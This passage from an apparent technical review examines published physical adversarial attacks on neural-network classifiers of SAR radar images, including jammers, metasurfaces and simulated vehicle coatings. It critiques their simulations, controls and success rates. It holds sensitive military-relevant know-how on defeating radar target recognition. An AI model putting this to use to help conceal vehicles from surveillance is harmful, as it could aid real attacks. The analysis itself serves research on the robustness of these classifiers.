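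Liu, Xia and Lei (2022), in *SAR-GPA*, used such surfaces to approximate a digital attack. They took a universal perturbation computed on pixels as a template, then searched for the sequences of phases, at a set of controllable points, that would produce the image closest to it. They report that the resulting examples effectively attacked three well-known networks and were much less noticeable than conventional jamming, which covers a whole area with noise. According to Lemeire and colleagues, the later SAR-PeGA method (Xia, Liu and Li, 2023) also places the surfaces on the target, focuses the modulated echoes with the range-Doppler algorithm, and searches for the phase sequence that comes closest to a universal perturbation.

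Closeness to a template is an awkward goal because the radar's limited band rules out part of the template, and the search can match its strong features while missing the faint ones that fooled the network. The Metasurface Interference-Guided Adversarial Attack, or MIGAA (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2024), does not use a template. In Lemeire and colleagues' account, it places phase-switched screens around the target, switches them with rectangular waves, forms the image with the range-Doppler algorithm, and maximises the classifier's loss directly, so it produces only effects that the modelled screen could create. Like some other attacks, it assumes one known viewing angle. In principle, a switched surface could escape this assumption more easily than a metal reflector because it could change its pattern during the pass, but it would have to measure the radar's direction and choose the pattern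 in time.

Researchers disagree about what to call these methods. *SAR-AE-SFP* classes both phase modulation and the scattering-model overlays as "pseudo physics", on the grounds that they produce perturbations for the finished image. The label is fair for the template in *SAR-GPA*, but less so for a method that computes an echo and then focuses it. Lemeire and colleagues, who chose plain metal for their own attack, point out that phase-modulating surfaces are still under development.

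### Transmitters and modulated amplitudes

A transmitter near the vehicle doesn't depend on the strength of its own reflection, because it can record the radar's pulse, alter the copy and send it back. In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, submitted in June 2025, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulate such a device. It divides the jamming signal into segments with different phases and weights their amplitudes to keep the sidelobes low. The attack adds this signal to the vehicle's echo and focuses the sum into an image. Differential evolution, a search method related to the genetic algorithm, adjusts the energy, extent, position and phases of the interference until the network misclassifies the image.

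If the original echo is unavailable, the method computes one backwards from the finished image. Because focusing is linear, adding interference to this echo and refocusing it is equivalent to adding the focused interference directly to the complex image, so computing the echo doesn't make the vehicle any more realistic. The method's realism comes from the interference, which has a form that a transmitter could send.

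The attack fooled the six tested networks on 71.3 to 99.4 percent of the MSTAR images. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 90.88 percent, although the six figures in their table average 90.2. On a dataset of five aircraft types, recorded in all four combinations of transmitted and received polarisation, the rates against one network were between 99 and 100 percent. DeepFool, which edits the pixels directly, averaged 94.9 percent on the same six networks.

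To achieve these rates, an attacker must know the original image, its true label, the network and the radar's imaging parameters, and must run a new search for each image. The attack therefore resembles the 99.2 percent case of Lemeire and colleagues more than the 69.1 percent case. The comparison table also contains no unoptimised jamming signal of the same power. Interference that covers part of a vehicle could confuse a classifier without being optimised, so it is hard to tell how much the search contributes.

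*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* (2026), from a Wuhan University journal, controls the strength of scattering centres instead of the phase of a signal. Its method, SAR-AMAE, separates the vehicle from the background by brightness, then searches for positions within the vehicle area and amplitudes within a SAR system's dynamic range that mislead the network. The perturbation starts as a parametric model of scattering centres, as in the overlays, and the method then simulates the radar echo to verify that the perturbation survives the imaging. The study does not tie the amplitudes to a particular device that would produce them.

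The average success rate was 35.81 percent over ten networks, both convolutional and Transformer designs. This is lower than the other figures, but the attack changes only a few pixels, all of which must be on the vehicle. In a comparison by Ruan and colleagues on five networks, a single-pixel attack succeeded on 5 to 36 percent of the images, and on 3 to 15 percent when confined to the target area. On some networks, the confined attack's success rate was barely above the ordinary error rate. By comparison, 35.81 percent is respectable. It is also more believable for a restrained physical attack than most of the figures above 90 percent, though the echo simulation would be more convincing as part of the search than as a check at the end.

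Other researchers have begun to attack detectors, networks that must first find the targets in a large scene. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) limits the energy of its perturbation and reports that it degrades detection while remaining hard to see. The paper claims "strong potential for physical realization" because the patch is consistent with how electronic jamming works on signals. Realizing that potential could still be difficult. If any part of the patch has to make a target darker, a transmitter could do this only by cancelling the target's echo, which requires precise control of phase.

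### Can a device deliver a digital perturbation?

Peng and colleagues suggested that jamming equipment such as phase-switched screens could produce their digital perturbations in the field. This is plausible in theory, because an attacker who knows the radar's signal and geometry perfectly could transmit the echo of any set of imaginary scatterers, at any position, and so create any complex image that fits within the radar's band. The shadow, the small number of objects and the fixed shape of a metal reflector would no longer restrict the attacker.

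But whether a weak return brightens or darkens a pixel depends on its phase relative to the scene. For every pixel he wants to change, the attacker would have to know the complex image of his own vehicle as that radar will form it on that pass. He would also have to keep his signal aligned with the vehicle to within a small fraction of a wavelength throughout the synthetic aperture.

Suppose the attacker gets the strength of the added return right but not its phase. Where that return is a tenth as strong as the existing one, the magnitude typically rises or falls at random by about 7 percent, and these changes average out to only a quarter of a percent. The computed pattern becomes close to random noise, which hardly ever misled the networks in the 2024 tests by Peng and colleagues. Phase matters less on very dark pixels, so part of the perturbation survives, but a gradient-sign attack darkens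 about as many pixels as it brightens.

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, deal with a similar difficulty in a simpler setting. Their networks recognise types of jamming from the one-dimensional signal that the radar receives, rather than from images, and the attacker adds a small perturbation to his own jamming signal. Xing and colleagues argue that digitally designed perturbations tend to fail when the receiver's clock drifts, the phase rotates or the noise level changes. They therefore choose a perturbation that works on average over many such random distortions. In tests across nine networks, this raised the average success rate against unknown networks by about 10 percentage points over the best earlier method. In simulations of the receiver, the signals also appeared to survive the matched filter.

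The remedy does not carry over easily to SAR. In Xing and colleagues' setting, the jamming signal and the perturbation leave the same transmitter, so a phase error rotates both together. In a SAR image, a rotation common to the whole scene would disappear when the processor takes the magnitude. The harmful error is the one between the transmitter and the vehicle. An attacker who cannot control it would have to look for a return $p$ that works on average over an unknown phase $\varphi$:

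$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\Big[L\Big(f\big(|O(s)+e^{i\varphi}O(p)|\big),\,y\Big)\Big]$$

For a weak return, the effects of different phases almost completely cancel in this average, because each phase that raises the loss has an opposite phase that lowers it by nearly the same amount. Only strong returns still have an effect after averaging. A switched screen or a transmitter could place such bright spots more freely than a corner reflector, including in the shadow, and could change them as the radar moves. The attacker still could not produce the faint, image-wide patterns of the digital attacks without also solving the phase problem, and none of these studies shows how to do that with real equipment.

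## Changing the surface of a simulated target

An object placed in the scene can darken part of a vehicle only if its echo cancels the vehicle's, which requires controlling the phase to within a couple of millimetres. An absorbing coating avoids this difficulty because it weakens the vehicle's own echo. If the coating multiplies the reflectivity $s$ at each point by a factor $m$ between 0 and 1, the image becomes

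$$I' = |O(ms)|$$

If a pixel's brightness comes from a single scattering centre, weakening that centre's echo darkens the pixel whatever the echo's phase. Phase matters when two echoes of similar strength share a pixel. If their amplitudes are 1 and 0.8 and their phases are opposite, the pixel has an amplitude of 0.2, and halving the weaker echo's amplitude raises the pixel's to 0.6.

Researchers at Central South University in Changsha designed two attacks that change a vehicle's surface. *SAR-SPA* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is the journal paper on one of them, and the preprint *SAR-AE-SFP* describes an earlier version. *SAR-PATT* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the other. Both attacks take place entirely in software. They use ray tracing, which follows the radar signal from surface to surface of a three-dimensional model. The simulation therefore accounts for parts of the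 vehicle hiding one another and for the signal bouncing between them, both of which the reflector studies left out.

### How RaySAR computes an image

Both attacks use the simulator RaySAR. Auer developed it in *3D Synthetic Aperture Radar Simulation for Interpreting Complex Urban Reflection Scenarios* (2011) to find out which parts of a building cause the bright spots in satellite radar images. He adapted POV-Ray, an open-source program for drawing realistic pictures, and released RaySAR as open-source software in 2016.

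The user supplies a mesh, a surface made of many flat triangles, and a few numbers that describe how each triangle reflects. RaySAR computes a diffuse return $I_d$, which the surface scatters in all directions, and a specular return $I_s$, which it reflects much like a mirror:

$$I_d = F_d\, I_{sig}\, (\vec N\cdot\vec L)^{F_b}, \qquad I_s = F_s\, (\vec N\cdot\vec H)^{1/F_r}$$

The scattering coefficient $F_d$ and the reflection coefficient $F_s$ lie between 0 and 1, and $I_{sig}$ is the strength of the incoming signal. The vector $\vec N$ is perpendicular to the surface, $\vec L$ points towards the radar, and $\vec H$ points halfway between the directions to the transmitter and the receiver. The exponents $F_b$ and $1/F_r$ set how quickly each return fades as the surface turns away from the radar.

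For a direct echo, the transmitter and receiver are in the same place, so $\vec H$ equals $\vec L$. A surface turned 10 degrees away from the radar keeps 98 percent of its diffuse return if $F_b$ has its default value of 1. With the roughness Auer suggests for a moderately rough surface, the specular return falls to just under a third at 5 degrees and to 1 percent at 10 degrees.

RaySAR traces the radar signal backwards. It sends a ray from each point of a grid in the sensor plane, finds where the ray first hits a surface, and checks whether anything blocks the radar's signal from reaching that point. If nothing does, it records a contribution to the image. It then follows the ray in the mirror direction to the next surface, records the contribution of the double bounce, and continues for up to five bounces.

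The path determines where each contribution appears. For a double bounce, the azimuth and range are

$$a = \frac{x_o + x_p}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + r_3}{2}$$

where $x_o$ and $x_p$ are the azimuth positions at the two ends of the path, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the lengths of its three legs. If the signal bounces off the ground and then off a vertical side of the vehicle, the path is always as long as the round trip to the line where the two meet. All these echoes therefore add up to one bright line at the foot of the vehicle. RaySAR sorts the contributions into pixels and adds them up.

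This procedure involves no chirp, flight path or matched filter. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui et al.) calls its method a "full-chain attack", but RaySAR skips the recording and focusing of echoes, which Lemeire and colleagues simulated. *Potentials and limitations of SAR image simulators* (Balz, Hammer and Auer, 2015) classes RaySAR as an image simulator, which produces a focused image directly.

RaySAR also has unlimited resolution, so it puts each contribution into a single pixel, without a point spread function or sidelobes. Changing one small surface can therefore alter one pixel without affecting its neighbours, which would not happen with a real radar. Blurring the finished image would restore some of the dependence between neighbouring pixels, but neither attack study describes doing this.

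### Whether the echoes add with their phases

*SAR-AE-SFP* describes its attack as optimising the "coherent energy accumulation" of the target's echo. RaySAR adds echoes coherently, using both the amplitude and the phase of each contribution, only if the user chooses that option. Otherwise, it adds the amplitudes as if all phases were zero. Auer uses this second method for simple shapes because it keeps faint parts of the image visible, but he uses coherent addition when he analyses real radar images.

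Whether a simulator adds echoes coherently can change the image considerably. Balz and colleagues simulated a small building both ways. With coherent addition, the faint lines extending from the double bounce almost disappeared, and so did much of the brightness where echoes from the ground and the building overlapped. The bright points from the corners of the windows kept their strength.

*SAR-AE-SFP* does not specify whether RaySAR added the echoes coherently or added only their amplitudes. Its method changes only the strength of the echoes, so the abstract of *SAR-SPA* is more accurate in referring to their "intensity" instead of coherent energy. If RaySAR added only amplitudes, weakening a surface's echo could never brighten a pixel in the simulation, though it sometimes would in a real image. Even with coherent addition, the simulated phase depends only on the length of the path, so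 a coated surface reflects with the same phase as a bare one. A real coating 2 mm thick could shift the phase by an eighth of a cycle by moving the reflecting surface closer to the radar.

The simulated brightness is a larger concern. Auer wanted to know where echoes appear and did not try to reproduce radar images realistically. His diffuse model assumes that a surface scatters equally in all directions, although he notes that most surfaces in cities do not. He accepted RaySAR's exaggerated diffuse returns because they make the outlines of objects easier to see. RaySAR also leaves out polarisation and speckle.

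Balz and colleagues say that simulators for target classification typically need a more sophisticated model of backscatter, including polarisation. They say another simulator, CohRaS, is intended mainly to produce training data for classifiers. The attacks on vehicle classifiers therefore rely on RaySAR to simulate backscatter, the property its developer modelled least carefully.

### Making a vehicle reflect like the ground

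The attack in *SAR-AE-SFP* moves the coefficients of each triangle towards those of the surrounding ground. In simplified notation, the new coefficient of triangle $i$ is

$$F_i' = (1-k_i)\,F_i + k_i\,F_{ground}$$

with separate values of $k_i$ for the reflection and scattering coefficients. At $k_i = 0$ the triangle keeps its original coefficient, and at $k_i = 1$ it has the same coefficient as the ground. The values start at random between 0 and 1. The vehicle reflects more strongly than the ground, so increasing $k_i$ weakens its echo.

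RaySAR does not provide a gradient, so the attack estimates one by simulating the images twice. It computes the network's average loss, adds a small amount $\delta$ to some of the values, and computes the loss again:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k} \approx \frac{L(k+\delta) - L(k)}{\delta}$$

Vehicle models contain tens or hundreds of thousands of triangles, and testing each one separately would require a new simulation per triangle. The attack therefore divides them into 20 groups and changes one group at a time. It appears to use a single difference in loss for each group. If so, all the triangles in a group move in the same direction, and the search has far less freedom than if it could move each triangle separately.

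The networks were trained and tested only on simulated images of MSTAR vehicle types, viewed from 15 degrees above the horizon at every degree of azimuth. Training used 70 percent of the images and testing used the other 30 percent. The networks recognised all the test images, which is not surprising because most of these images had close neighbours in the training set.

For each vehicle, the attack searched for one set of coefficients to work in 36 views, 10 degrees apart. Like the reflector arrangements of Lemeire and colleagues, each set is a single physical change intended for all directions. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on the 36 views after random and optimised changes to the coefficients.

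| Vehicle | Accuracy after random changes (%) | Accuracy after optimised changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 88.89 | 2.78 |
| BRDM-2 | 100 | 0 |
| BTR-60 | 100 | 100 |
| T-72 | 100 | 16.67 |
| ZIL-131 | 100 | 13.89 |
| ZSU-23-4 | 100 | 80.56 |

Each image accounts for 2.78 percentage points. The attack worked on nearly every view of four vehicles, had little effect on the ZSU-23-4, and failed completely on the BTR-60.

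Cui and his co-authors then viewed the altered T-72 from all 360 directions and tested the images on ten networks. The average success rate was 84.17 percent for azimuths of 0 to 59 degrees, but only 48.00 percent for 120 to 179 degrees. They suspect that the position of the virtual camera made the networks more sensitive on one side. It is unclear why it would, because the training images covered the circle evenly. The search may instead have neglected some sides of the vehicle, since it maximised the average loss over all views. An adversary who does not know where the radar will come from cannot rely on the higher rate. The test also kept the elevation fixed, and every test view was within 5 degrees of one used in the search.

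In another experiment, they changed one part of the T-72 at a time. The front armour had the largest effect, the body and gun barrel had limited effects, and the side skirts, turret and tracks had only slight effects. They attribute this ranking to surface area, saying that the front armour, body and barrel make up most of the surface.

Large surfaces matter more in RaySAR than they would to a real radar, because the diffuse model gives a large plate a strong return even when it is turned well away from the radar. A real smooth plate at the same angle is already dark, so coating it would change little. On a real tank, the parts that matter most could therefore be the small corners between plates, which hardly affect a ranking by area.

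### An adversarial pattern or a dimmer vehicle

An adversarial example is interesting because a small, specific change fools the network when a random change of the same size does not. A vehicle that reflects almost like grass is hard to recognise simply because it has little contrast with a grassy background. *SAR-AE-SFP* describes the aim as making the target look more like the background and its features less distinct. The success rates could come mostly from this loss of contrast rather than from the particular pattern of coefficients.

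Several of the results would fit that explanation. According to the study, the most effective part to change was one of the largest. Changes computed against one network also fooled others, sometimes more often than they fooled the network they were designed for. Cui and his co-authors attribute this transfer to the altered contrast between the vehicle and the background. A pattern tailored to one network's weaknesses would more often work best on that network.

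The random control counts against dimming as the explanation, but not decisively. Random changes hardly affected accuracy, so disturbing the surface was not enough on its own. However, the paper does not report how much each version weakened the vehicle's total echo. If the optimised vehicle was much dimmer than the random one, the dimming could have lowered accuracy, rather than the pattern.

The reported settings do not help reconstruct the difference. The search used a step size of 0.001 and 25 rounds. If it updated each group once per round, the values of $k_i$ would have moved by only a few hundredths, which seems too little to explain the T-72's fall from 100 to 16.67 percent. It presumably made more updates, but readers would need the final average of $k_i$ to know how close the vehicle came to matching the ground.

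Two further controls would settle most of this. One would weaken all the triangles by the same factor, chosen to match the vehicle's total echo in each view after the attack. The other would shuffle the optimised coefficients among triangles of similar size and orientation, which preserves the dimming but destroys the pattern. If either control fooled the network about as often as the attack, dimming would be the better explanation. The echo strength has to be matched before the image is scaled, because scaling divides by the brightest pixel and can make the grass brighter when the vehicle is dimmed.

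The networks had no class for an empty field, so they had to name some vehicle even if the target had almost vanished. If the ResNet-50 called every faint vehicle a BTR-60, dimming would fool it on the other vehicles but leave its accuracy on the BTR-60 at 100 percent. Cui and his co-authors instead attribute the attack's failure on the BTR-60 to its outline and texture, which they say differ too much from those of the other vehicles. A table of the classes the network chose would help to decide between these explanations.

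The reason for the error matters a good deal when judging a network's robustness, because failing to recognise a target with hardly any echo does not indicate a weakness specific to neural networks. The reason may not matter to someone who only wants to hide a vehicle.

### From scattering points back to the mesh

Luo and colleagues allow the surface to become brighter as well as darker and penalise large changes, so simple dimming is a less likely explanation for their results. They split the simulation into two stages. The ray tracer produces a list of scattering points, each with a position and an intensity, and a second, differentiable stage turns this list into an image. They can therefore compute directly how the network's output changes with the intensity of each point, instead of estimating gradients through RaySAR.

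The search changes the original intensities $x$ to new values $x'$ by minimising

$$c\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + H(y_{wrong},\, f(x'))$$

Here $f(x')$ is the network's output for the image made from the new intensities. The first term keeps the changes small, and the second, a cross-entropy, decreases as the network assigns a higher probability to the wrong class it already ranks as most likely. A mathematical substitution keeps every intensity between 0 and 1. During the search, the method discards the smallest changes so fewer points need altering.

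The method then converts the changed points into changes to the surface. For each point, it finds the nearest triangle and searches for the scattering coefficient between 0 and 1 that brings the simulated intensity closest to the desired one. If several points fall on the same triangle, it uses only the point whose intensity changed most. RaySAR then simulates the vehicle again with the new coefficients, and the network classifies the result.

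Luo and colleagues call the first stage a digital attack, although it does not edit the pixels of a stored image, and the second a physical attack, although it is simulated. Comparing the two stages shows how much of the attack survives when a list of points has to become a surface. The table gives the average fooling rates over six convolutional networks, and its last column shows the loss between stages with VGG-16 excluded.

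| Vehicle | Triangles in the mesh | Changed points (%) | Changed surface (%) | Loss (points) | Loss without VGG-16 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 207,830 | 99.02 | 97.87 | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| Van | 139,097 | 92.58 | 76.60 | 15.98 | 5.4 |
| Jeep | 93,927 | 77.14 | 67.02 | 10.12 | 8.4 |

The car lost almost nothing. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its fine mesh, in which a small triangle may correspond to a single scattering point. On a large triangle, one coefficient applies to many points. If one of ten points should become much brighter and the others should stay the same, their method brightens all ten.

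The number of triangles alone does not explain the averages, because the van has more triangles than the jeep but lost more. Luo and colleagues point out that the altered triangles on the van were larger. The van's average also depends heavily on VGG-16, on which its fooling rate fell from 95.52 to 26.39 percent. Without that network, vehicles with more triangles lost less, with the car losing least, then the van, then the jeep. With only three vehicles, this order could easily be a coincidence, and the drop on VGG-16 still needs an explanation. Perhaps the points had formed a delicate pattern that the larger triangles could not reproduce.

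For the van on ResNet-50, the fooling rate rose from 77.42 to 81.67 percent after the transfer to the surface. Spreading a change over a whole triangle can evidently fool a network more often than the intended pattern did. Luo and colleagues ran no control with random coefficients on the same triangles, so it is unclear how often such accidental changes would have fooled the network by themselves.

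Much of the loss comes from the mesh, not directly from radar physics. Dividing each flat triangle into many smaller ones could let the coefficients follow the scattering points more closely without changing the vehicle's shape. This would probably reduce the loss in the simulation, but it would make the surface harder to manufacture. Luo and colleagues hope to group the altered triangles into larger areas so that a real version is easier to make.

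The small loss for the car is therefore poor evidence that a digital attack keeps its strength in the physical world. Both stages used the same simulator, viewing direction and exact model of the car, and neither included a point spread function. The comparison leaves out errors caused by differences between a real vehicle and its model, or between a real radar and RaySAR.

The method also depends on the diffuse return, since Luo and colleagues change only the scattering coefficient, reasoning that objects usually reflect radar signals diffusely. This assumption is doubtful for a vehicle's smooth metal plates, which reflect microwaves much like mirrors. To make the changes in practice, they suggest absorbing materials where the coefficient falls and small corner reflectors where it rises. A corner reflector is a poor substitute for a slightly brighter triangle, because its return comes from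 several bounces and varies differently with size and direction.

### One surface for each view

*SAR-PATT* takes the position of the radar as an input and computes the coefficients for that view. Luo and colleagues leave a universal attack for several views to future work, so their fooling rates do not apply to one surface seen from all sides. The fooling rates are more comparable to the reflector result of 99.2 percent, for which the attacker knew the viewing direction exactly, than to the azimuth results in *SAR-AE-SFP*.

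They also report testing robustness at angles of 19, 21, 23, 25 and 27 degrees, turning the vehicle through a full circle at each. These are presumably elevation or incidence angles, because the vehicle already turns through every azimuth, but the paper calls them azimuths. Against ResNet-50, the fooling rates were at least 99.32 percent for the car and 98.91 percent for the van, and between 51.94 and 58.77 percent for the jeep.

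The description suggests that the method computed new coefficients at each angle. If so, the test shows an attack can be found from many directions, but not that a coating designed for one direction works from another. The van's rates are also much higher than the 81.67 percent in the main experiment against the same network, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Simulated vehicles among measured ones

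Luo and colleagues simulated the car, jeep and van with RaySAR and added them to ten classes of measured MSTAR images, including SLICY, a test object made of simple geometric shapes. The six networks correctly classified between 92.4 and 98.7 percent of the combined test set. All the attacks targeted the three simulated classes.

This mixture gives the networks an easy way to tell the two groups apart, because the measured images contain speckle and sidelobes and RaySAR produces neither. A network could use this difference to recognise that an image is simulated and then choose among only three vehicles, without having to learn what distinguishes a jeep from a T-72.

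The fooling rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Getting a jeep classified as a van might require only a small change, since both classes are simulated, while getting it classified as a T-72 would mean overcoming the difference between simulated and measured images. The average rates count both errors equally. Reporting them separately would show whether the attack overcomes that difference or mainly makes the classifier confuse the three simulated vehicles with one another.

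Simulating every class, as in *SAR-AE-SFP*, removes the shortcut but leaves no measured images. The SAMPLE dataset partly solves this problem because it contains simulated and measured images of the same vehicles. Researchers could train a network on the measured images and check whether it recognises the simulated vehicles without any attack. They could then change the surfaces in the simulation and count only the additional errors. But they could not apply the new coating to the vehicles in the measured images, so testing it on real radar data would still require a coated vehicle and another flight.

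## Digital and physical attacks compared across convolutional and Transformer models

*SAR-AE-SFP* concludes that changing a vehicle's surface works better than digital attacks. It reports that "attack efficiency" improves by over 30 percent on convolutional networks and over 13 percent on Transformers, and that the attack transfers well to other networks. This is surprising because a digital attacker can set an image's pixels freely, while someone who coats a vehicle controls them only indirectly, through the radar's imaging process.

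"Efficiency" here means how far the attack lowers a network's accuracy. The word more often refers to the work needed to get a result, and an attack can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

### Gains over universal perturbations and patches

*SAR-AE-SFP* used a simulated T-72 and ten networks to compare the optimised surface with random changes to the surface, a universal perturbation (one pixel pattern for all images) and a patch (a pattern confined to a small part of the image). Each result is based on only 36 views, so a gain of just over 13 percent could be five views, and one of just over 30 percent could be eleven.

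Comparing the coating with a universal perturbation is reasonable in one respect, because both must work in every view without changing. But the attacks had no common limit. The coating could alter every triangle of the vehicle's mesh until it reflected like the ground, whereas a universal perturbation can change each pixel only by up to a fixed amount. The paper does not give that amount or the size of the patch.

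The networks had also learned the simulated images well enough to make no mistakes on the test set. *SAR-AE-SFP* suggests that overfitting to the T-72 made the universal perturbation ineffective. Even random changes to the surface cut DenseNet121's accuracy by 25 percent, so the optimised attack's perfect score against it is partly due to the network's fragility.

A later comparison shows how much the choice of competing attack matters. Ruan and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *SAR-AE-SFP*, tested SAR-SPA, the later version of the surface attack, on seven vehicles. Their percentages are consistent with 360 views per vehicle instead of 36. The table gives the percentage of views that ResNet50 misclassified for the six vehicles in both comparisons.

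| Vehicle | Universal perturbation, *SAR-AE-SFP* | Surface attack, *SAR-AE-SFP* | Universal perturbation, Ruan and colleagues | Surface attack, Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 2.78 | 97.22 | 91.39 | 95.83 |
| BRDM-2 | 0 | 100 | 98.89 | 98.06 |
| BTR-60 | 0 | 0 | 73.33 | 83.89 |
| T-72 | 13.89 | 83.33 | 81.11 | 87.22 |
| ZIL-131 | 8.33 | 86.11 | 32.50 | 32.50 |
| ZSU-23-4 | 2.78 | 19.44 | 45.83 | 46.39 |

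The surface attack's average rose from 64 to 74 percent, while the universal perturbation's rose from under 5 to over 70 percent, so the physical attack's lead on this network shrank from 60 points to less than 4. The patch had failed on all six vehicles in the first comparison, but in the second it fooled ResNet50 on up to 56 percent of the views.

A looser limit on pixel changes or different training could explain the change. ResNet50 misclassified about 2 percent of the unaltered images in the second comparison, so it was not the same perfectly fitted network as in the first. Either way, the first comparison is weak evidence of what a competent digital attack can do.

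*SAR-AE-SFP* reports that every attack on the BTR-60 failed and attributes this to the vehicle's distinctive outline and texture. In the later tests, SAR-SPA fooled each of the eight convolutional networks on at least 72 percent of the BTR-60 views, while its success against the ZIL-131 on ResNet50 was far lower than before. If the three-dimensional models stayed the same, the BTR-60's shape cannot have protected it in the earlier tests. The particular trained network is a likelier reason for those failures.

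The next table covers all the networks. *SAR-AE-SFP* reports the results in the first two columns, which show the surface attack's success on the T-72 after 25 and 50 passes of the search. Ruan and colleagues report the results in the other three, which are averages over seven vehicles. All values are percentages.

| Network | T-72, 25 passes | T-72, 50 passes | Surface attack, seven vehicles | Universal perturbation | Patch |
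|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | – | – | 74.67 | 52.26 | 30.24 |
| GoogLeNet | 77.78 | 72.23 | 68.25 | 31.98 | 20.04 |
| VGG16 | 63.89 | 63.89 | 63.05 | 14.41 | 18.33 |
| ResNet50 | 83.33 | 86.11 | 76.75 | 72.06 | 29.92 |
| InceptionV3 | 58.33 | 52.78 | 59.96 | 46.55 | 35.16 |
| DenseNet121 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.00 | 86.11 | 65.82 | 60.83 | 19.13 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 97.22 | 97.22 | 75.64 | 65.87 | 19.88 |
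| EfficientNetV2 | 97.22 | 100 | 82.52 | 70.28 | 14.45 |
| Vision Transformer | 16.67 | 16.67 | 15.24 | 16.35 | 19.60 |
| Swin Transformer | 30.56 | 55.56 | 30.99 | 25.91 | 31.14 |

The surface attack beat the better of the two other attacks on every convolutional network, by margins ranging from 5 points on ResNet50 to 45 points on VGG16. Its advantage of over 13 percent on Transformers disappeared. It did slightly worse than the patch on both Transformers, and also worse than the universal perturbation on the Vision Transformer.

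In the 2025 journal paper on SAR-SPA, Cui and colleagues no longer give separate gains for the two families. In the abstract, they claim an average improvement of "over 15.65" in the success rate. This figure probably comes from the later comparison on ten networks, where SAR-SPA averages 61.3 percent and the universal perturbation 45.7 percent, a difference of 15.6 points. The average gain is 19 points on the convolutional networks but 2 points on the Transformers.

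An attacker with access to the image files would normally tailor the perturbation to each image. In a separate experiment on five convolutional networks, Ruan and colleagues compared digital attacks of this kind with SAR-PTAMA, another attack that they count as physical. SAR-PTAMA fooled the networks on 26 percent of the images on average. The one-step gradient attack reached 50 percent, and JSMA, which changes only the most influential pixels, reached 80 percent. The limits on the attacks again differed, however.

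The success rates of digital attacks can be compared when the attacks are held to the same limit on perturbation size, but there is no such common limit for a coating and a pixel pattern. A fairer experiment would simulate the coated vehicle, measure how much the coating changes each image, and allow the digital attack the same total change. It would also vary the amount of coating, because a single pair of success rates cannot show which attack is more effective for a given amount of change.

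### The cost of finding an attack

An attacker with access to the network can compute the gradient for all the pixels of an image at once, in roughly the time the network needs to classify three images. The simplest pixel attack needs only one such gradient, while the physical searches need much more computation, as the table shows.

| Attack | What one search produces | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | One altered image | 1 gradient |
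| PGD with 20 steps | One altered image | 20 gradients |
| SMGAA scatterers | One altered image | Up to 9,000 gradients |
| *SAR-PATT* | A surface for one view | Up to 50 gradients, then a search for each altered triangle |
| One reflector, direction known (Lemeire and colleagues) | A position for one view | 600 loss evaluations |
| Four reflectors (Lemeire and colleagues) | An arrangement for all views | 2,400 loss evaluations |
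| *SAR-AE-SFP* | A surface for 36 views | At least 18,000 renderings |

The 2,400 evaluations come from a population of 40 arrangements over 60 rounds, and the number understates the work. Each evaluation averages the loss over many views, about 144 for the 2S1, so the search for that vehicle has to produce and classify some 346,000 images. Lemeire and colleagues can compute the reflector's response for every direction in advance and look it up, but they still have to focus the echoes for each view. If $F$ is the number of samples per pulse and $S$ the number of pulses, the cost of one evaluation over $N$ views grows as

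$$N\,F\,S\,\log(FS)$$

A 5-microsecond pulse sampled 600 million times a second yields 3,000 samples. With nearly 6,000 pulses in a full aperture, the processor would have to handle nearly 18 million samples to produce an image of a few thousand pixels. Much of this work seems avoidable, because a reflector always focuses to a spot of nearly the same shape. A stored copy of that spot, shifted and scaled, could probably replace most of the focusing during the search.

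*SAR-AE-SFP* uses 20 groups of triangles, 25 passes and 36 views, which requires 18,000 renderings if the search updates each group once per pass and reuses the previous loss. Recomputing that loss each time would double the number. At one second per rendering, 18,000 renderings would take five hours for one vehicle and one network. Without the grouping, a mesh of 100,000 triangles would need 90 million renderings, which would take almost three years at the same speed.

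RaySAR provides no gradient, so the search needs another round of simulations for each group of triangles. *SAR-PATT* needs only 50 steps because its second stage is differentiable, and its authors want to build a fully differentiable radar simulator. Such a simulator would remove much of the difference in computation, which therefore comes from the software as well as the physics.

Counting per image slightly overstates the pixel attacks' efficiency advantage, because one physical search covers many views. Running the single-reflector search separately for each of the 1,164 images of the 2S1 would take about 698,000 image evaluations, twice as many as the search for the four-reflector arrangement. But 1,164 one-step pixel attacks need only 1,164 gradients, so none of the simulated physical attacks comes close to the pixel attacks in computational efficiency.

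The number of queries matters less if the attacker has a copy of the network, because a few hours or days of computing cost little compared with making and mounting the objects. If the attacker had to run every trial on the opponent's system, hundreds of thousands of queries would be impractical. The attacker would then need to develop the attack on a surrogate network and depend on it transferring to the opponent's.

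### Why the Transformers resisted

After 25 passes on the T-72, the surface attack fooled the eight convolutional networks on an average of 82 percent of the views and the two Transformers on 24 percent. Even with only 36 views per network, this gap is too large to be due to chance. *SAR-AE-SFP* suggests that complex networks overfit the speckle in the background, which makes them more sensitive to changes in contrast between vehicle and background. The paper adds that, within each family, the attack works better on the more complex networks.

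Their own results do not fit this well. ShuffleNetV2, which is designed to be small, failed on 97.22 percent of the views, while VGG16, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, failed on 63.89 percent. The Vision Transformer isn't a simple network either, and it resisted best. RaySAR doesn't model speckle, so the networks could have overfitted to speckle only if someone had added it to the images.

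For the Swin Transformer, at least part of the gap comes from stopping the search early. Its failure rate rose from 30.56 percent after 25 passes to 55.56 percent after 50, slightly higher than InceptionV3's. The search was limited to 25 passes because most of the results had levelled off by then. The Vision Transformer's failure rate stayed at 16.67 percent, so more passes of the same search would probably not have raised it.

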